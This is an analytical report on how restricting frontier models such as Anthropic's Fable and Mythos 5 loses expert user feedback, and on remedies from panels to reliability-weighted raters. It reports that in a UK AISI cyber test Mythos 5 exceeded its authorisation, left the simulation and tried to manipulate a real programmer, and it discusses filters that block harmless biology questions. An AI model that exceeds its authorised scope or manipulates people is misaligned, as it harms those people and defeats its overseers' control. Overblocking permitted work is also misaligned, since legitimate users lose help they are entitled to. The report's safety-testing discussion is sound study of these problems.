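The US government delayed two companies' models in June 2026, but in different ways. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, it issued Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back later that month, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

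*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in a statement quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The request is therefore well established, but the explanation that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities came from an unnamed source.

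It is less clear who decided which customers got access. Roytburg and Nolan report that the government had to clear the customers, but also that OpenAI described sharing names and getting feedback. A White House official later denied that the government had given OpenAI approval or that OpenAI needed it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI planned to release the model to the public on 9 July, according to DW.

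Anthropic's two latest delays, announced on 30 November, are its own decision. Some news reports treated them as one. The first is a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The second is a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This pause has no fixed length. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on it. Anthropic still offers Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks before the announcement.

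Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. A finished model can therefore go for weeks with hardly anyone using it for ordinary work. People found the faults in Claude in 2025 and in Claude Code in 2026 through that kind of use.

### One model in two versions

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so feedback on one can help Anthropic improve the other. A correction made in training can reach both versions, whether an accountant using Fable or a bank's security team using Mythos reported the problem.

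The two versions largely overlap. When Fable's filters detect a question about a dangerous subject, they pass it to a less capable model. At Fable 5's launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In the other 95 per cent or more, the public was using the same model as the vetted organisations. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3.

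But the remaining sessions cover the subjects for which Anthropic restricts Mythos. For most uses of Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. A virologist who catches a mistake in one of those answers is correcting an older model. Her feedback may reveal little about Mythos, and only vetted scientists can find its mistakes in virology.

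Since Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity filters have let anyone with access to Fable use it to look for flaws in source code. Programmers outside the vetted organisations can therefore notice when the model reports a flaw that isn't there, though they can't test how well it would attack a network.

The filters can also raise false alarms by mistaking harmless questions for dangerous ones, and the public version could lose useful feedback on these mistakes when experts move to Mythos. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. It later changed the biology filters, and reported in its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models that false alarms were less common than at Fable 5's launch. The complaints may have influenced this, but Anthropic had already promised on the day it launched Fable 5 to reduce false alarms, so it might have made the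 same changes without them.

A biologist can explain why a blocked question was harmless much better than most people can. Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work triggers the filters to apply for looser ones. A team that gets them has little reason to keep complaining about Fable, while a biology teacher with a personal account still gets the false alarms. This closely resembles Hirschman's account of demanding parents who leave for a private school.

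Anthropic can still learn from the application, though, because a team may have to explain why it needs looser filters by describing the work that the current ones block. The teacher benefits from the team's departure if Anthropic uses these descriptions to correct the public filters, but not if it only grants the exemption.

### What a few testers can find

Government testers have found serious faults in restricted models and published their findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, including Mythos 5, on simulated company networks between 25 and 28 July 2026. The iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in 10 of 122 attempts, a model did something the testers hadn't authorised. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, went outside the simulation and tried to manipulate a real programmer.

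Ordinary users might never have reported this, because few would have given a model a whole network to attack, and fewer would have checked every step.

Small tests, though, are like panels of hired experts in being poor at finding rare faults. The models in these tests misbehaved in about 8 per cent of attempts, but a fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts would have only about an 11 per cent chance of showing up in 122. The public would also use a model for many kinds of work that the testers hadn't thought of.

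Fable 5's launch may be an example. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. None of them found a method that worked for a wide range of hacking tasks. The government issued its directive three days after the launch, and Anthropic believed the directive was a response to a newly discovered way around the safeguards.

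Public access may have quickly exposed something the selected testers missed, but Anthropic doesn't say who discovered the method, and it could have been a government tester. The demonstration Anthropic saw revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic says other public models could find them without any trick. The company had never expected its safeguards to be perfect.

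Outside testers have also published results on what restricted models can do. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Coverage of Gemini 4 Carbon on the day Google announced it reported that the model made false statements at a higher rate than its predecessor on a test of factual knowledge. People without access to a restricted model can use results like these to criticise it, but they can't check its answers in their own field.

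By default, Anthropic stores its vetted customers' conversations with Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it does the same for Fable. Some customers are exempt. This monitoring is meant to catch misuse, so it is unlikely to detect when a model gives a well-meaning scientist the wrong dose for an experiment on mice.

No known evidence shows that restriction has made either version worse. Both have improved on Anthropic's benchmarks. Fable's score on one coding test rose from 32.4 per cent with version 5.1 to 49.1 per cent with 5.2, and Mythos's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 61.7 to 76.3. Either might have improved more with a wider range of users, and neither test measures false alarms or rare misbehaviour. A better test for the public version would be to have biologists write a fixed set of harmless questions and count how many of them Fable's filters block, before and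 after more biology teams move to Mythos.

### Can testers afford to criticise?

A security company that relies on Mythos has a reason to be careful about what it says in public, because Anthropic decides whether it keeps its access. It has much less reason to hide a fault from Anthropic, since it wants the model to work. If partners do behave this way, Anthropic still gets their reports, but outsiders hear only good news and can't judge whether Anthropic has dealt with the faults they reported.

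AISI's July results show that at least one tester is willing to publish an embarrassing finding. But AISI is a government body that doesn't sell anything built on Mythos, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a private company would do.

Even government testers can be denied access to a model before its release. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic hadn't let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Around the same time, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, so European officials were testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

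Anthropic gave no reason for this, and British officials were worried that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, so it would be unfair to treat it as punishment for the July results. Still, testers who read the story will learn that the developer can leave them out of the next round, and some may become more cautious.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They include METR, which tests what advanced models can do, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. These evaluators can see far more than a customer can, including models that nobody outside the company is using yet. But Anthropic lets them in voluntarily and could stop. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators.

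Some of METR's work reaches the public through Anthropic's own documents. The system card for the 5.1 models reports that METR's findings matched Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the outside tester is free to publish disagreement. The 5.2 system card also includes a METR report, going by the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

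Anthropic has at least changed its published assessment in response to bad news. In the same system card for the 5.1 models, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Very few people use a model in such tests, so a small number of reports evidently affected the estimate.

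### Security and unequal access

The argument for restriction is strongest in cybersecurity, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Axios reported in April that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write programs to exploit them. Opus 4.6, then the latest public Claude model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Defenders have to repair as many flaws as they can, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. If defenders get the model a few weeks earlier, they can repair some flaws before attackers know about them.

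Using public feedback to improve such a model would put people at risk, and those harmed by its worst answers wouldn't be the ones rating them. Someone who gets a wrong tax deadline from a chatbot suffers from the mistake and can complain. But when a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the criminal is satisfied with the answer, and the patients who suffer never see it.

Critics of the restrictions object to the unequal access and to how the government arranged it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access would undermine the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Others told Fortune that the government had created an informal licensing system. It had no published criteria or right of appeal, so officials could favour some companies over others, and the losers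 would have no legal remedy. OpenAI agreed to the June request but said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

Unequal access can also weaken security. An engineer at a small hospital may need Mythos as much as one at a bank, but she has less time to apply and is less likely to be invited. Anthropic has partly addressed this by building Mythos into Claude Security, a product for finding flaws, which it made available to all Claude Enterprise customers in September. Those customers can use the product and report its mistakes without direct access to the model, but a hospital without an Enterprise plan can't.

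How much feedback is lost to a restriction depends heavily on how long it lasts. The public got Gemini 4 Carbon less than two weeks late, and if Google did use that time to improve the guardrails, the released version may have been better than the one people would have had in October. Mythos's full abilities in hacking and biology have been closed to the public since April. For feedback on those abilities, Anthropic depends on its staff, its vetted customers and the testers it lets in, however many people use Fable.

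## Which remedies would restore the lost feedback, and at what cost?

Businesses that keep their data out of training can still choose to share some of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes for this, but neither programme covers much of the expert work that public models are most likely to miss.

### Asking businesses to share

An organisation that joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program lets Anthropic train on its staff's Claude Code sessions. According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, the setting applies to everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic notifies them. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves sooner. Customers with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their data, can't join.

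The programme excludes the Claude apps and any API use unrelated to Claude Code. A law firm with a Team plan therefore can't use it to share its lawyers' corrections to a contract. The programme restores some of the training signal for programming, where automated tests are already a partial substitute, but none for law or medicine.

OpenAI's data-sharing programme covers more subjects and sometimes pays. *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes three kinds of data that organisations using OpenAI's API can share: thumbs-down feedback from the Playground, the tests and training examples they have written for their own products, and their ordinary requests with the model's answers. Sharing is off by default for all three. Enterprise customers can't share ordinary requests and answers, and zero-retention customers can't share anything.

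The tests may be the most useful of the three. For example, a tax-software company might have written 200 questions with the answers its accountants expect. If it shares them, OpenAI can use those expert judgments to test a new public model before launch. OpenAI runs shared tests for free, up to seven times a week.

OpenAI gives some organisations free tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, in exchange for their ordinary requests and answers. They get up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. The offer began in December 2024, and OpenAI extended it beyond its planned end in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*. OpenAI presumably thinks the data is worth the cost, though it may also want to attract developers.

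Free tokens matter more to a start-up than to a large hospital group. OpenAI also asks participants not to share anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, which rules out most of what doctors and lawyers work on.

Neither company gives a participation figure. They also haven't published a comparison of models trained with and without the shared data, so we can't tell whether these programmes have improved a public model.

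A business might be more willing to help an AI developer find faults in a model than to let the developer train on its work. Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session and may then ask for the transcript. Anthropic says in its documentation that it can't train on the ratings or the transcripts. A bank that would never allow training on its code might share transcripts on these terms, which would give Anthropic's engineers real examples to investigate. The bank can also turn the survey off or keep the ratings in its own systems.

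### Learning from conversations that nobody reads

Developers can also look for patterns in business conversations without anyone reading them. Anthropic's tool for this is Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), described in the company's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then writes a short description of each remaining group, and researchers see only the descriptions and the counts.

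A developer could use this to learn whether users corrected a factual claim, and on what subject. If accountants at many firms kept correcting the same filing deadline, the developer would find out without seeing or training on any client's file. Anthropic points out that this kind of analysis can reveal patterns nobody expected, whereas ordinary tests require someone to know in advance what to look for.

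The best evidence that outsiders can use the tool is the pilot in which Anthropic ran studies for groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic reports that the Stanford group found more than half involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, so the tool can detect how people react as well as what they discuss.

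But the pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, whose feedback is hardest to get. OpenAI has analysed ChatGPT Enterprise messages in a similar way, though not to look for faults.

The privacy protections also hide rare faults. Suppose the tool drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, a fault would have to affect at least one conversation in 5,000 to show up. A dangerous mistake that affects one in 100,000 would appear two or three times and be dropped. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially. The tool is therefore much better suited to common complaints from professionals than to the obscure subjects where losing a few experts does the most damage.

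Claude's reading of the conversations can be wrong too. Anthropic warns researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Claude can also miss mistakes that the user accepted.

Confidentiality is the most serious objection. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in credits to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and they couldn't. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of the system and recovered private medical details from up to 65 per cent of the synthetic conversations they targeted.

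Anthropic considers such an attack on the live system possible but impractical, partly because the company reveals a sample's dates only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving more researchers access makes an attack easier, and that only formal privacy guarantees would be enough. Because their attack relies on seeing the system's output, a developer could reduce the risk by not publishing what it learns from business customers, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the developer had acted on those findings.

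Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that when Clio is used for research, employees see no raw conversations or customer-specific data. A separate version used for safety produces results that can be traced to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see them. A hospital that agreed to the research analysis would want to know that it wasn't also agreeing to the safety analysis.

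The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time because Anthropic's employees checked every description of a group before releasing it. Following the same users for a year would show whether skilled people are leaving, but it would be even harder. Anthropic's privacy analysis assumes that each study draws a fresh random sample, and the company says it would have to revisit this for research that follows people over time.

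### Panels that outlast a contract

A standing panel is a group of users whom a developer consults repeatedly. Its main advantage is that people can stay on it whichever plan they use. If a pharmacist on the panel moves to her hospital's business account, the developer can keep paying her to spend an hour a month with the public model. She could also compare its advice with the advice she gets from the model she now uses at work.

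OpenAI has tried something similar with ordinary people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to contested questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

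Staff and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The exercise is good evidence that a panel can influence a developer's written rules. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it consulted them only once.

Other projects consult the public more regularly. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who don't use AI, and plans to repeat the survey. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, holds recurring discussions and turns the results into tests for AI models, as its *Democracy and AI* describes. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes consulting people around the world through the chatbots they already use.

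Discussion can change what people ask for, and it lets them express conditional views that a thumbs-down can't. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in a forum on AI agents preferred to use them for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if there were safeguards such as privacy protection and user control.

These projects are about what people want, so they wouldn't catch factual errors such as a wrong drug dose. For that, a developer would need a second panel, chosen for knowledge of particular fields. Paying 50 members in each of 20 fields $100 each for an hour a month would cost $1.2 million a year. That is very little for a company with billions in revenue, though finding and vetting the members would add to it.

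Like hired experts, a panel of this size would miss most rare faults, but it would be better at detecting decline. If the same 50 nurses judged each new public model's answers to a fixed set of questions, the developer could tell whether its models were getting worse at nursing, no matter how many nurses had stopped using the product. Interviews could help explain why. Anthropic already tells participants in its AI-led interviews that it may analyse several interviews with the same person together to see how their views change.

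### Giving better raters more weight

A developer could also get more out of the skilled users who remain, since one of their votes can be worth 16 less accurate ones. It would first have to identify the accurate raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together, building on a 1979 method for estimating observers' error rates.

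Here is a simplified version with three raters and no ties.

1. Guess the right answer to every comparison, for example by taking the majority's choice.
2. Score the raters by how often they agree with these guesses. Suppose Ana scores 90 per cent, and Ben and Carl score 60 per cent each.
3. Use the scores to revise the guesses. If Ana picks answer A while Ben and Carl pick B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4. The chance that A is right is therefore 80 per cent, and Ana overrules the majority.
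4. Score the raters again. For this comparison, Ana gets 0.8 of a point, and Ben and Carl get 0.2 each.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores settle.

The full method also tracks the kinds of mistake each rater makes, such as calling too many comparisons a tie. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. With the scores above, a unanimous comparison would count about 1.7 times as much as the one Ana decided. So an expert who disagrees with everyone else can change the label, but the model learns less from that comparison.

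Huang and colleagues tested the method with two small models, two datasets and three ways of training on comparisons. It improved 32 of the 36 results. In one typical case, a model's win rate on difficult requests rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Some of the benefit came from identifying comparisons with no clear winner and leaving them out of training. In the MultiPref dataset, the method classed 29 per cent of comparisons as ties, compared with 12 per cent for a simple vote.

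These gains don't show that the method identified the experts. Automated judges scored the models, and Jha found that three AI judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts. The method also gave unreliable scores to people who had judged only a few answers, a group that would include many busy specialists.

The bigger problem, which it shares with the method Aczel and colleagues propose, is that when most people make the same mistake, Ana will look unreliable because she is right. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater, but it too depends on most comparisons being reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how consistently they answer when the same question comes back later, in different words or in a different order. That doesn't rely on the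 majority, though people can be consistently wrong.

Testing raters on questions with known answers is more dependable. Suppose a pharmacy test has 20 questions with two options each, and the pass mark is 16. About 96 per cent of people who are right 90 per cent of the time would pass, but only 5 per cent of people who are right 60 per cent of the time would. The table applies this test to the earlier example of a persuasive error, which skilled users spot 90 per cent of the time and the product's 800,000 other users spot only 45 per cent of the time.

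| Skilled users who remain | Accuracy if every vote counts | Accuracy if only people who pass the test count |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 54% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 77% |
| 42,000 | 47% | 67% |

If the developer counts only votes from users who pass a test in the relevant field, those votes still favour the right answer even after most of the skilled users have left. The developer wouldn't have to test everyone, since a few thousand volunteers would provide enough votes. But experts would have to write a test for each field and replace the questions as the answers leaked.

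The test also can't detect dishonesty. An employee of a drug company could pass it easily and then vote for every answer that recommends the company's products. The developer could limit how much any one account's votes count, and check votes on medical answers against published sources.

### What would make people report more?

Some skilled users stay on the public product but never report anything. Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay to look for ways to make reporting easier. They inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. They studied the other 32 in detail, then asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess the feedback tools in 12 products. Each person rated the tools in three products on 11 criteria, such as how easy they were to find.

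They used the results to design a new form and tested it with 13 eBay users. Each user imagined running into a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it.

Everyone could find the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when they were below the answer, and people readily used them for unhelpful responses. But some people with a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, looked for another way to report it because they thought the buttons were only for voting. So the design most chatbots use may lose some of the reports that developers most need.

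The wording of feedback forms also put people off. Existing products offered reasons such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which the eBay staff found unclear. The users doubted that they could judge whether an answer broke copyright or privacy law. A copyright lawyer could judge the copyright question, but would have no way to tell the developer that their report deserved more attention than a guess.

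Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs, with a visible label, and adding a separate "Report a problem" option for serious faults. After voting, people should be able to choose from six to eight reasons, plus "Other", and write a comment in a reasonably large box. All of this should be optional. The form should also let people withdraw a report, and should explain who will see it and what data goes with it.

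AI developers would need to ask skilled users two more questions, what the answer should have been and how they know. A pharmacist could enter the correct dose and name the official leaflet it came from, and an employee with no medical training could check the dose against the leaflet in a few minutes.

The study can help find confusing designs, but it didn't measure whether the new form produced more reports or more accurate ones. People may also behave differently when the fault is real and they are in a hurry. eBay funded the research and employs two of its four authors, and all the evaluators worked there, which is a reason to test the advice elsewhere. However, the faults they found in eBay's and other companies' forms are easy to check.

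A better feedback form costs little to build, but users have to fill it in without pay, and someone has to read the reports. Some of the eBay users doubted that anyone would read them. A developer that can't afford to have the reports read would do better to ask users for less.

### Public reports, rewards and outside testers

Even with a good private form, users cannot see whether anyone else has reported the same fault. A public register could list each fault with an example, the date and the developer's reply. People could add to it without being customers, so it would suit experts who have left for another product. Outsiders could also see how long repairs take.

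A public entry that explains how to get around a safeguard can help people misuse a model. When Anthropic shared the results of its pilot, it told researchers what people had tried to do but withheld descriptions of how they had evaded its safeguards. Anthropic says this affected less than 5 per cent of the conversations in each study. A register could likewise keep such details private until the developer had dealt with them.

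People who look for serious faults may have to break a product's terms of use to find them, and could lose their accounts or be sued. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith, avoid other people's data and report what they find. A developer can add one to its own terms at almost no cost, but can also withdraw it. A law would give researchers more secure protection, and could also cover employees who report a fault in a model their employer has bought.

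Payment would deal with the complaint that users work for nothing. Software companies have long paid outsiders for reports of security flaws, and OpenAI's 2022 competition for reports about ChatGPT gave its winners credits. Security flaws are easier to judge than misleading answers, though, because a company can test whether an attack works. It may need a lawyer to assess a report that a legal answer is misleading.

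Reviewing reports could easily cost more than the rewards. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports, 1 per cent of them are valid, and it pays $500 for each valid one. The rewards come to $50,000. If each report takes ten minutes to review at $60 an hour, reviewing costs $100,000. The rewards would also attract people who use AI to write plausible reports of faults that don't exist. Asking for a source the reviewer can check would discourage some of them.

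Outside testers need access that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. Anthropic's agreements with the three research groups are a useful model. Anthropic could review the groups' work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

But Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and it had the final say over what data they received. An agreement for a restricted model would have to go further. It could guarantee testers two years of access, for example, and let the developer end it early only for a security breach. The developer then couldn't drop a tester for publishing unfavorable findings, but it would also find it harder to replace an incompetent one.

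### What could the law require?

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to monitor those systems after release. As Frik and colleagues explain, providers must actively collect, document and analyse relevant data for as long as a system is in use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit.

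A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because millions of people use it, so this duty doesn't cover most default products. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but giving a user the wrong tax deadline would rarely count as one.

Extending the monitoring duty to popular chatbots would mainly protect the information used for oversight. It might not bring in feedback from skilled users, because there is no official standard for collecting user feedback. A company might satisfy a loose rule with a thumbs-down button. A stricter rule could require it to publish how many detailed reports it received in fields such as medicine and law, how many it confirmed, and how long it took to respond. Large developers could do this easily, but small ones might struggle.

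Lawmakers could also limit how long a developer may offer a model only to selected customers. A limit of a few months would change nothing for a model like Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened to the public after 13 days. But it could force Anthropic to release Claude Mythos 5.2 to everyone, including criminals who would then have a powerful hacking tool, and that would be far worse than losing some feedback.

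Under a safer rule, the developer could keep the model restricted but would have to use what it learns from that model's customers to improve the public version. For instance, when a biology team applies for looser filters, Anthropic would have to use the harmless questions that were blocked for that team to test the public filters. The team could remove confidential details first.

### From being heard to changing a decision

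Most of these remedies would give developers better information without obliging them to act on it. Frey and Schneider call voice with a binding result "effective" and voice without one "affective". OpenAI's 1,000 participants had only affective voice, because OpenAI's reviewers decided which proposed changes to adopt.

Users who are given a vote may not use it. In 2009, Facebook let its users vote on a change to its policies and promised to follow the result if 30 per cent of active users, or 60 million people, took part. Only about 600,000 voted. Few ChatGPT users are likely to study a proposed change to a reward model.

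A vote would also be a poor way to settle facts. If a chatbot's users voted on the correct dose of a drug, the pharmacists among them would be outvoted whenever most users shared a mistake. On other questions, well-organised groups could win votes, such as the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Frey and Schneider accept that transparent procedures invite manipulation.

One of Frey and Schneider's examples, Madrid's online platform for public proposals, is more promising. The city council has to consider any proposal that 1 per cent of the city's population supports. A developer could make a similar commitment about faults. If five verified pharmacists reported the same wrong dose, for example, it would have to check the answer within a week and publish the result. The reports would trigger a check without deciding its outcome, so a group with a grudge or a product to sell would gain little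 from a false report.

A panel could have more power over launches. If most of its nurses judged a new model's advice less safe than the old one's, the developer would have to delay the launch until it had investigated. OpenAI has already promised to let its testers' impressions block a launch, but those testers are its employees. An outside panel would be harder to overrule, but a false alarm would keep a better model from everyone for a few weeks.

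Any of these powers could give more influence to people who already have plenty. Large companies have account managers, and the data-sharing programmes mostly attract organisations that build software. If panel seats went to the biggest customers, the public product would come to suit them. A developer could instead choose members by field, pay them enough that a nurse who works shifts can afford to take part, and require them to declare their employers.

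Questions of taste, such as whether the chatbot should sound warm or brisk, should go to a separate panel of ordinary users, including people who have never paid for it.
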